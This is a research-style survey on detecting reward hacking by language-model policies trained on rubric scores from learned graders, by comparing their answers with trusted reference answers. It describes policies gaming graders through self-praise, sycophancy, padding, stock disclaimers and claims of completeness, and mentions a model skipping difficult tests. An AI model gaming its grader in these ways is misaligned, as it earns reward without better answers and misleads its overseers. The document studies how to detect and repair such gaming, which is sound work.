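# Detecting specification gaming in learned graders by comparison with reference answers

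## Graders, rubrics and reference answers

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the scoring by comparing the final number with the known one or running the code against tests. Most questions people ask a language model can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model, called a learned grader, to score the answers of the first, called the policy. The policy can then learn to get higher scores from the grader without giving better answers.

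One way to detect specification gaming is to have the same grader score a reference answer, which is an answer to the same question from a source that developers trust independently of the grader. If the policy's answer earns credit that the reference answer does not, developers can check what the credit was for, lower the weight of whatever rewarded the wrong thing, and train again. Researchers have tested these steps separately, but no known study has run them all in sequence.

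### Why models grade open-ended answers

A good reply to a medical question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, so no answer key can cover them all.

One kind of learned grader is the reward model, a network that developers train on many human choices between pairs of answers. It outputs a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need a large supply of comparisons. The alternative is a judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers. A judge that returns one mark out of ten needs no comparisons, but the mark doesn't show why the answer received it.

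A rubric splits the mark into parts. The term comes from educational assessment, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check one by one. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition about the answer, such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours".

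Rubrics were already used to evaluate finished models when Gunjal and colleagues began using them as a training signal. They had language models write rubrics for roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of seven or eight criteria per question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on scores that GPT-4o-mini assigned using these rubrics. Their best variant beat training on scores given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Much of the later research on gamed rubrics reuses this design, and often the data.

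### The rubric score

Let a rubric have $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. When all weights are positive, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

which is the share of the available points that the answer earned. The division makes scores comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

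Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. A verdict of 1 then means that the fault is present, and the formula has to change. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, award points for each fault that an answer avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_{j} |w_j|}$$

This score stays between 0 and 1. *RuACT* (2026), a paper on criteria that give no training signal, instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive weights only, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. For any one question, the two scores differ only by a fixed shift and scale, so they rank the answers in the same order, with the same relative spacing.

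In an example from the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues, a 65 kg man has severe metabolic acidosis, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a full requirement of 780 mEq but recommends about 150 mEq, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. Suppose answer A includes the 780 mEq calculation and the patient's values but recommends the whole amount without a warning, while answer B is only "about 150 mEq".

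| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | no |
| Shows the steps, then the adjusted dose | 3 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | no |
| Reads the base deficit as a reason for caution | 2 | no | no |
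| Fault: gives the full amount, omits the risk | −1 | yes | no |

Answer A gives five times the recommended dose, yet it scores higher under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, earning 8 of 23 points (0.35) to answer B's 6 (0.26).

The sign of a criterion's weight is easy to get wrong. In a chemistry rubric from the same collection, the fault criterion is that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, but its weight is −1, so a judge that applied it literally would penalise a correct answer. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues phrased such criteria positively ("avoids misinformation") and gave them a positive weight. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the negative form and explained in the judge's instructions, with examples, that "met" means the bad thing happened.

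The judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single mark from 1 to 10, without using a formula. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results this way and called fixed weighted sums brittle. But a single mark doesn't include a verdict on each criterion, so a developer who wants to know which criterion the policy is gaming needs the explicit sum.

### How training uses the score

The usual training algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm that relied on an extra network to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO takes that expectation from the scores themselves. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same question (sixteen, in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues). Each such answer is a rollout. The grader scores all of them, and rollout $i$ gets the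 advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A rollout's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the scores of the others in its group.

A criterion on which all rollouts get the same result therefore gives the policy no training signal. It adds the same amount to every score and to the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. For example, four rollouts might be graded on three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. If all four meet the first criterion, and one also meets both of the others, one only the second, one only the third and one neither, the scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. If all four failed the first criterion instead, the scores would be 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and the same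 distances from it. Cutting the first weight from 5 to 1 would also make no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the change of scale.

Rollouts often all receive the same verdict on a criterion. *RuACT* counted 122,768 pairs of question and criterion during one medical training run. No rollout met the criterion in 25.19% of them and every rollout did in 35.69%, so about 61% of the verdict sets did not help distinguish the rollouts. A whole group of rollouts provides no training signal only if the total scores tie, since other criteria can still separate the rollouts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), in which the rubrics change along with the policy, attributes such ties almost entirely to rubrics on which every answer passes every criterion, and hardly ever to rubrics on which every answer fails every criterion.

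A criterion's assigned weight is a poor guide to its effect in training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also note that a criterion's points express how much it should count but don't indicate how well its verdict separates the current rollouts.

A criterion reinforces a trick only while some rollouts in the group use it and others do not. Once all of them use it, the criterion neither reinforces nor discourages it. Comparing verdicts within the group can then no longer expose the trick, because the group contains only the policy's own answers. Rollouts that all pass a criterion can also differ in quality. *RuACT* had an independent judge grade more finely and found differences in quality among the rollouts for 71% of the criteria that all of them had passed.

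### Credit for the wrong reason

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. "Reward hacking" is a common synonym. In one case, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot flipped the red block over instead. Learned feedback can be gamed too. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. In an early study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that optimising hard against a learned reward model eventually lowers the quality that the model was meant to measure.

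The term "specification gaming" describes behaviour, whatever the motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reserves "reward-seeking" for a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can game a test without any such belief, for instance if it has a narrow habit of marking difficult software tests to be skipped. Comparison with a reference answer uses only the answers and their scores, so it can provide evidence of gaming but not of the motive.

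Within a rubric, a criterion can pay out for the wrong reason in three ways, and they need different repairs.

A judge may give false credit, which means crediting something that the answer does not contain. For example, an answer might recommend 150 mEq without giving a reason, and the judge might still mark "explains why the first correction is only partial" as met because the reason is easy to infer from the dose. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges also give credit when an answer meets only half of a two-part requirement, or discusses the right topic without making the required claim. How often this happens depends heavily on the judge, and it can happen even when the criterion is sound.

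The judge's verdict may also be correct even though the criterion is a poor sign of quality. If a rubric rewards advice to see a doctor, one stock sentence at the end of any answer earns the points. A better judge would still award them, because the sentence is there. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify correctness or that penalise unwanted content. They attribute this to rubric writers finding it much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. Training a policy on such a rubric therefore rewards it for adding material, with little incentive to check that material.

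A sound criterion can also carry too much weight. In the bicarbonate example, applying the formula is reasonable to reward, but it counts for as much as recommending the safe dose, which is part of why the dangerous answer wins. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, sets its weights so that good layout cannot make up for dangerous advice. One safety criterion adds 6 points for a pass and subtracts 5 for a failure, while a formatting failure subtracts only 1.

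Real exploits do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits. An answer that claims to be complete may get credit for criteria it doesn't meet. But the judge may be right that a padded answer meets more criteria, even if the answer is worse to read.

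### Four uses of a reference answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* contains all four uses relevant here. We distinguish them because the same text can be good for one and useless for another.

A rubric can be based on a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues showed one to the model that wrote the criteria. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions, policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers. However, using the same answer later to test the rubric is somewhat circular.

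A reference answer can be shown to the judge. In one baseline, the judge read the policy's answer alongside the reference answer and scored it by comparing the two. Policies trained on these scores reached 31.7%, compared with 23.9% for policies trained with a judge that saw only the policy's answer.

A grader can score a reference answer exactly as it scores the policy's answer. The score gap is the policy's answer's score minus the reference answer's score. Gunjal and colleagues used a similar comparison to test judges. They took 3,027 answers vetted by clinicians, had a language model write a subtly worse copy of each, and counted how often the judge scored the vetted answer higher.

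A reference answer can also be a hidden check that does not affect the reward. In the science runs, the policy trained on rubric scores, and its accuracy against the GPQA-Diamond answer key indicated whether the gains extended beyond the rubric.

The chemistry question mentioned above asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, with an explanation. Its reference answer is a single sentence that gives only the conclusion, ethanol. That is adequate as a hidden check on the conclusion but far too weak as a rival answer, since it meets one of the six positive criteria and earns at most 6 of 25 points. Any honest answer with an explanation would beat it. Even the much fuller bicarbonate reference answer omits two blood values that its own rubric requires.

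The word "reference" has other meanings in this literature. Mahmoud and colleagues use a "reference panel" of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), and their "reference reward" is the rubric score that follows from the panel's verdicts. Neither involves a reference answer. Descriptions of GRPO, such as the one in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), also mention a "reference policy", which is usually an earlier copy of the model being trained. The algorithm penalises the model for drifting too far from the reference policy.

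## What a comparison with a reference answer can prove

Suppose a grader scores the policy's answer to a question at 0.75 and the reference answer at 0.67. The grader may have made a mistake, or the policy may have written the better answer. Nobody can tell which from the scores alone, so any conclusion drawn from the comparison needs a premise from outside the grader.

### The misordering argument

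Let $U(a)$ be the true quality of an answer $a$, which nobody observes directly, and let $R(a)$ be the grader's score. The argument has three steps:

1. The reference answer is at least as good as the policy's answer: $U(\text{ref}) \ge U(\text{pol})$.
2. The grader scores the policy's answer higher: $R(\text{pol}) > R(\text{ref})$.
3. So the grader has put the policy's answer above one that is at least as good. It has misordered the pair.

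Whether the first premise holds depends on where the reference answer came from. The reference only has to be at least as good as the answer it is compared with. Developers can check the second premise from the scores, but they should average several gradings because a judge may score the same text differently each time.

If the reference is strictly better, the grader has reversed the true order. If the two answers are equally good, it has given different scores to answers that should have tied. This error is milder, but it still matters in training. If two rollouts differed in the same way, GRPO would reinforce a difference that doesn't affect quality.

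The first premise becomes less likely to hold as the policy improves. A clinician's answer may be better than nearly everything a small model writes at the start of training but only half of what it writes at the end, so the same score gap is good evidence early on and poor evidence later. A widening gap isn't informative either. With a fixed rubric and judge, the reference answer's score stays constant, so the gap widens because the policy's score is rising, as it should in any successful run. The reference score is useful only as a threshold. Once the policy's score passes it, either the policy's answers are better than the reference or the grader is wrong.

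A negative gap, where the policy's answer scores below the reference, doesn't prove that the grader scored the policy correctly. The grader can give the policy false credit on two criteria and still score the reference higher because the reference earned more on other criteria.

### Splitting the score gap by criterion

Because a rubric score is a weighted sum, the score gap splits exactly into one contribution per criterion:

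$$R(\text{pol}) - R(\text{ref}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(c_j^{\text{pol}} - c_j^{\text{ref}}\bigr)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j^{\text{pol}}$ and $c_j^{\text{ref}}$ are the verdicts on criterion $j$ for the two answers. The formula also works for fault criteria with negative weights if the denominator becomes $\sum_j |w_j|$.

Consider a medical question with four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Reference | Policy | Contribution to the gap |
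|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | 5 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Says when to seek emergency care | 3 | yes | no | −3/12 |
| States its limits | 2 | no | yes | +2/12 |
| Recommends a clinician | 2 | no | yes | +2/12 |
| **Score** | 12 | 8/12 | 9/12 | +1/12 |

Suppose clinicians agree that the reference answer is better, because a patient who doesn't know when to go to hospital is in more danger than one who hasn't read a disclaimer. The grader has then ranked the two answers in the wrong order. The last two criteria seem to be at fault because they gave the policy's answer its lead, but several different repairs would make the reference answer score higher.

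| Repair | Policy | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last two weights | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Raise the emergency-care weight from 3 to 5 | 9/14 | 10/14 |
| Withdraw false credit for "states its limits" | 7/12 | 8/12 |
| Credit the reference with recommending a clinician | 9/12 | 10/12 |

The last repair is plausible, because an answer that tells a patient when to go to hospital has arguably already recommended a clinician, and a judge that reads too literally could miss that. The rubric might also lack a criterion for whatever makes the reference answer better. So one comparison proves that there is an error in the weights, the verdicts or the list of criteria, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

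If the verdicts are right, the comparison restricts the weights. Both answers include the diagnosis, so its weight cancels, and the reference scores higher exactly when the emergency-care weight exceeds the other two combined. Only the ratios between weights matter. Halving the last two gives 5, 3, 1 and 1, which produces the same scores as 10, 6, 2 and 2. Lowering the weights of the suspicious criteria therefore has the same effect as raising all the others in proportion, but not the same effect as raising only one of them.

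A second comparison can distinguish between the two changes to the weights. Suppose the same four criteria apply to another question, where the reference answer contains only the correct diagnosis and the policy's answer contains everything except the diagnosis. The policy scores 7/12 and the reference 5/12. If the reference is again the better answer, halving the last two weights removes the misordering by tying the answers at 5/10. Raising the emergency-care weight to 5 makes the misordering worse, because the policy then scores 9/14 and the reference 5/14. Each trusted comparison adds an inequality that the weights must satisfy, which shrinks the set of acceptable weights.

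### Inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in robotics and driving derived these inequalities long before anyone trained language models on rubrics. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, meaning no other behaviour would score higher.

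The closest match to a rubric is a method by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that competent drivers can't write down how much a safe following distance should count against keeping away from the kerb. Their method assumes that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided, and it searches for weights $w$ that satisfy

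$$w \cdot \mu_{\text{expert}} \ge w \cdot \mu_i + t$$

for every policy $i$ found so far. Here $\mu$ is the average value of each feature, discounted over time, and $t$ is the margin by which the expert wins. The algorithm picks the weights that make the margin as wide as possible, trains a new policy on them, adds that policy to the list and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin. For graded answers, the features are the criteria and $\mu$ is the share of answers that meet each one. Abbeel and Ng search for weights that satisfy the inequality, whereas an audit of a rubric takes the existing weights and looks for cases that violate it.

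More data doesn't necessarily reveal the true weights. When $t = 0$, setting every weight to zero satisfies all the inequalities, because every answer then ties. Giving weight only to criteria that the reference answers always meet also satisfies them, even if that discards sound criteria. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. For one class of problems, they show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This is a reason to collect reference answers to varied questions instead of many answers to similar ones.

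The inference also depends on how the expert behaves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that any such method needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward, and that this relationship is very complex in humans. A doctor who writes three lines between appointments may leave out a caveat for lack of time. An algorithm that models the omission as a deliberate choice will assign the caveat little value.

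Abbeel and Ng don't need to recover the true reward weights, because a policy that matches the expert's average on every feature scores the same as the expert under any weights, including the true ones. This guarantee doesn't carry over to a learned grader, whose features are a judge's verdicts rather than facts such as whether a car has collided. The policy can learn to make the judge decide that an answer "explains why the first correction is only partial" when it doesn't. A policy could therefore match the reference answers on every recorded criterion while giving worse answers.

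Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They update a reward so that it rises on expert answers and falls on the policy's answers. Their reward comes from a trained critic, but the same rule applied to an unnormalised rubric score would change each weight by an amount proportional to

$$\text{average of } c_j^{\text{ref}} \;-\; \text{average of } c_j^{\text{pol}}$$

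which is the verdict difference from the decomposition with its sign reversed. In the four-criterion example, the diagnosis weight would stay put, the emergency-care weight would rise and the last two would fall. The rule doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement, so a criterion also loses weight if the policy has simply become better at it than the experts. As the policy's answers approach expert quality, there is less and less for the comparison to find. Cai and colleagues observed unstable training with a critic that labelled single answers as "expert" or "policy", and replaced it with one that compares two answers and may declare a tie.

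Another approach is to measure which behaviour is better instead of assuming that the reference is. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) pair behaviour from a policy trained on a faulty reward with behaviour from an older or hand-built policy, and elicit a preference for each pair. The older policy can therefore be mediocre. They note that when the reward misorders a pair, one can repair it either by raising the reward of the preferred behaviour or by lowering that of the other. They favour lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous, and they discourage changes where the original reward already agreed with the preference. These choices rest on an assumption about where errors usually lie, which they relax over successive rounds in case it is wrong.

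### Collecting enough comparisons

One rollout may be a fluke, so developers should grade many rollouts for each question. If 12 of 16 rollouts meet a criterion and the reference answer does not, the difference on that question is 0.75. The rollouts need to be a random sample. Comparing only the best-scoring of 16 with the reference will inflate the gap, because the highest of 16 noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

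Sampling more rollouts per question measures the policy more precisely but doesn't add reference answers. With sixteen rollouts per question, all sixteen are compared with the same reference, so an oddity in that reference affects all sixteen comparisons. Two hundred questions with sixteen rollouts each therefore provide two hundred independent comparisons, not 3,200.

When a rubric is written separately for each question, data from other questions cannot test its specific criteria. For example, "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" applies to only one patient. Developers can instead pool criteria by type, such as all those that reward a disclaimer or all those that require a specific number. This tests the type as a whole, which can look harmless on average even when a few badly worded criteria cause all the problems, so someone still has to read the individual cases.

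The test should be paired, because the policy and the reference answer the same question. Suppose 200 questions each have a criterion that rewards recommending a clinician, and one random rollout per question gives these results:

| | Reference meets it | Reference does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy meets it** | 90 | 52 |
| **Policy does not** | 18 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the 70 questions on which the policy and the reference differ, because the 130 on which they agree don't favor either one. Of the 70, the policy alone meets the criterion on 52 and the reference alone on 18. If neither had an advantage, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. With several rollouts per question, developers can average the differences within each question and then test whether the mean across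 questions differs from zero.

Testing many types of criteria makes false alarms likely. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing is wrong. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, uses a method that also allows for correlated items. It simulates 5,000 data sets in which no item favours either group, finds the largest test statistic in each, and flags a real item only if its statistic exceeds 95% of those maxima. In a rubric audit, a developer could get the same effect by randomly swapping the labels "policy" and "reference" within each question, applying each swap to all criteria at once.

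Even a very small p-value shows only that the judge credits the policy more often than the reference on this type of criterion. The policy may deserve the credit. In the table above, it may really recommend a clinician more often than the reference does. The open question is whether it does so more often than we would expect from the quality of its answers.

### Differential item functioning

Educational testing has a method for this kind of problem. If one group of students does better than another on an exam question, the question may be unfair, or the group may know the subject better. To distinguish between these explanations, testers compare students of equal ability. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to a 1979 definition by Scheuneman, under which a question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their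 group. A question that doesn't meet this definition shows differential item functioning (DIF). Testers usually measure ability by total test score.

For a rubric, the items would be types of criteria, the test-takers would be answers, and the two groups would be policy answers and reference answers. Ability would be the answer's overall quality. For example, a developer might sort 200 answers into two quality bands and look at the criterion "recommends a clinician".

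| Quality band | Policy answers that meet it | Reference answers that meet it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 3 |
| Higher | 18 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 3 |
| Both together | 78 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.5 |

Overall, the two groups look similar, at 78% and 70%. Within each band, however, the policy's odds of meeting the criterion are three times the reference's. The overall figures hide this because most reference answers are in the higher band, where the criterion is easier to meet. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio:

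$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band $s$, $A_s$ policy answers meet the criterion and $B_s$ do not, $C_s$ reference answers meet it and $D_s$ do not, and $N_s$ is the total. The ratio is $(6 + 3.6)/(2 + 1.2) = 3$. A value of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, measures the size of DIF by multiplying the logarithm of this ratio by 2.35. According to *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and values of 1.5 or more as large. The value for the clinician criterion is about 2.6.

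The difficulty is measuring quality. The total rubric score is convenient but includes the criteria under suspicion. If the policy has learned a trick that raises every verdict, such as announcing that its answer is complete, matching on the total score hides the trick completely, because the method detects only criteria that are more inflated than the others. Testers reduce the problem by setting the ability scale with anchor items, which they have reason to think are free of differential item functioning (DIF). The developer could use the correct diagnosis as an anchor in a medical rubric, or could match answers on an independent judge's rating.

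*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) notes that the standard procedures reliably flag items but don't identify which behaviour causes the difference, and testers normally examine a flagged item before they remove it. Flags can also be very common. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how language models do on translated and English versions of benchmarks. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. At a similar rate, a rule that cut the weight of every flagged criterion could reduce the weight of about half the criteria in a rubric.

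Testers have long applied DIF analysis to automated essay scoring, as *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes, but that work compares groups of students. Related work on language-model graders has started to appear. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a Rasch model, which explains each rating by the strength of what is being judged, the difficulty of the item and the strictness of the rater. It adds a term for each combination of rater and item, and tests whether language models that rate comments for hatefulness become stricter or more lenient depending on which group a comment targets. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tests whether judges favour their own selections, using a regression that separates this effect from the judge's strictness and the quality of the model that made the selection.

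No known study divides the answers into policy answers and reference answers, but the same models would allow it. For answer $i$ and criterion $j$, a developer could fit

$$\log\frac{P(c_{ij}=1)}{P(c_{ij}=0)} = \theta_i - \delta_j + \gamma_j\, z_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $z_i$ is 1 for policy answers and 0 for reference answers. A positive $\gamma_j$ means that the policy meets the criterion more often than its quality explains. Anchor criteria, with $\gamma_j$ fixed at zero, are necessary here as well. Without them, the model can't distinguish a policy that gains on every criterion from a policy that writes better answers.

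Such models can also reveal overlapping criteria. In the four-criterion example, one stock sentence ("I can't examine you, so please see a doctor") could meet both "states its limits" and "recommends a clinician" and earn 4 points, more than the emergency advice. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) checks for such overlap in rubrics that language models apply to search results. It removes the part of each verdict that overall quality explains, then measures the correlation between what remains for two criteria, treating an absolute value above 0.2 as a warning. In one of its data sets, this step reduced the average correlation between criteria from 0.60 to 0.12, so most of the apparent overlap came from good results meeting many criteria at once. The paper also cautions that a rubric can pass every such check and still miss aspects of relevance, because the checks cover only the criteria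 in the rubric.

### From a misordered pair to reward hacking

Showing that a grader misordered two answers does not prove that training has gone wrong. Two formal definitions of reward hacking help to separate these claims.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a true reward and a proxy, the imperfect measure that training uses. They call the two hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

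$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. A misordered pair of answers is enough to establish this, provided that the reference answer is strictly better. Take two policies that behave identically except on one question, where one always gives the policy's answer and the other always gives the reference answer. Their averages differ only through that question, so the grader and the true objective rank them oppositely.

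"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives an example that works like a rubric. A robot earns points for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe in the paper's sense, because it never reverses a true ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether crude weights are safe also depends on the true values. Equal weights are safe if the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because they rank cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

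Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same. This condition is strict because a policy can choose between answers at random. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and the grader scores them 0, 2 and 3, which puts every pair in the right order. A policy that tosses a coin between the worst and best answers has an average quality of 1.5 and an average score of 1.5, while a policy that always gives the middle answer has a quality of 1 and a score of 2. The grader therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Comparing single answers can show that a grader is faulty, but it cannot prove that the grader is sound, however many pairs are compared.

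So finding that a grader is hackable is not surprising by itself. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that good behaviour with a low proxy score usually matters less than bad behaviour with a high one, because training is unlikely to find the low-scoring behaviour. The reference comparison is useful because it finds the more worrying case in practice, an overrated answer that the policy has already written.

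Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the earlier definition too restrictive and define both reasonable proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary human driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

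Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a language model, using a larger and more robust reward model in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Optimising a smaller reward model lowered the score to 9.16, but adding a penalty for moving away from the base policy raised it to 16.94. They did not train on the larger model directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it as well.

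The same run can be classified differently under the two definitions. Suppose the base policy's answers have an average true quality of 50, the trained policy's answers 60 and the reference answers 80, and the grader scores the trained policy above the references. The grader is hackable by the 2022 definition, but no reward hacking has occurred by the later one, because true quality rose during training. A comparison with the reference answers can't establish hacking in the later sense, because it doesn't measure whether the policy has improved or declined since training began. Measuring that change requires an independent measure of quality for both the base and the trained policy.

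Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much true improvement a rise in the proxy guarantees. Let $g$ be the policy's gain over the base policy on the proxy, in standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. The gain in true reward, again in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

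where $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy, and grows quickly when it often does things that the base policy rarely did. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has moved further, so that $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The calculation needs no reference answers, although someone has to rate a sample of the base policy's answers to estimate $r$.

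Under this definition, a grader can also misorder a pair without any gaming by the policy. A proxy has to track quality only on the kind of behaviour the base policy produces, and it may be wildly wrong elsewhere. A human expert's text may be very unlike anything the base policy would write, so a grader that ranks the model's own answers sensibly could still score it too low for brevity or an unfamiliar layout. Developers can check for this by comparing the base policy's answers with the reference answers before training starts, because reinforcement learning cannot have caused a misordering that is already there.

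## What a reference answer must satisfy to be trusted

The misordering argument holds only if the reference answer is at least as good as the policy's answer. Whether a reference qualifies depends on where it came from, what it contains and who has seen it. Some of these conditions matter only for certain uses.

| Assumption about the reference | For the score gap | When a judge reads it | As a hidden check |
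|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | needed | needed | needed |
| It is at least as good as the policy's answer | needed | not needed | not needed |
| It covers what a good answer may contain, or the comparison allows for other good answers | needed | needed | needed |
| The judge applies it | not needed | needed | only if a judge does the checking |
| Its errors are independent of the grader and the rubric | needed | needed | needed |
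| It resembles the policy's answers in length, form and available information | needed | partly | not needed |
| The policy has not seen it | needed | needed | needed |

### Correctness

If the reference is wrong, a grader may be right to score the policy's answer higher. Suppose the bicarbonate reference had recommended the full 780 mEq. Every answer with the safe dose would then earn credit that the reference did not, and a developer who trusted the reference would reduce the weight of the most important criterion in the rubric.

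Even a small share of wrong references can spoil the results, because the policy outscores wrong references more often than correct ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 references are wrong. The policy outscores 25 of those 30, and it also outscores 40 correct references by gaming the grader. The developer gets 65 flags, and 38% of them come from wrong references, although only 3% of all references are wrong. It is therefore more useful for an expert to check the flagged references than a random sample. The expert should see the two answers without labels, since knowing which is the reference may lead them to defer to it.

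The checker also needs the right expertise. In a small test reported in *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for writing rubrics automatically, people without expert training re-annotated 367 criteria from the Prof Bench benchmark and agreed with the experts on only 64% of them. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

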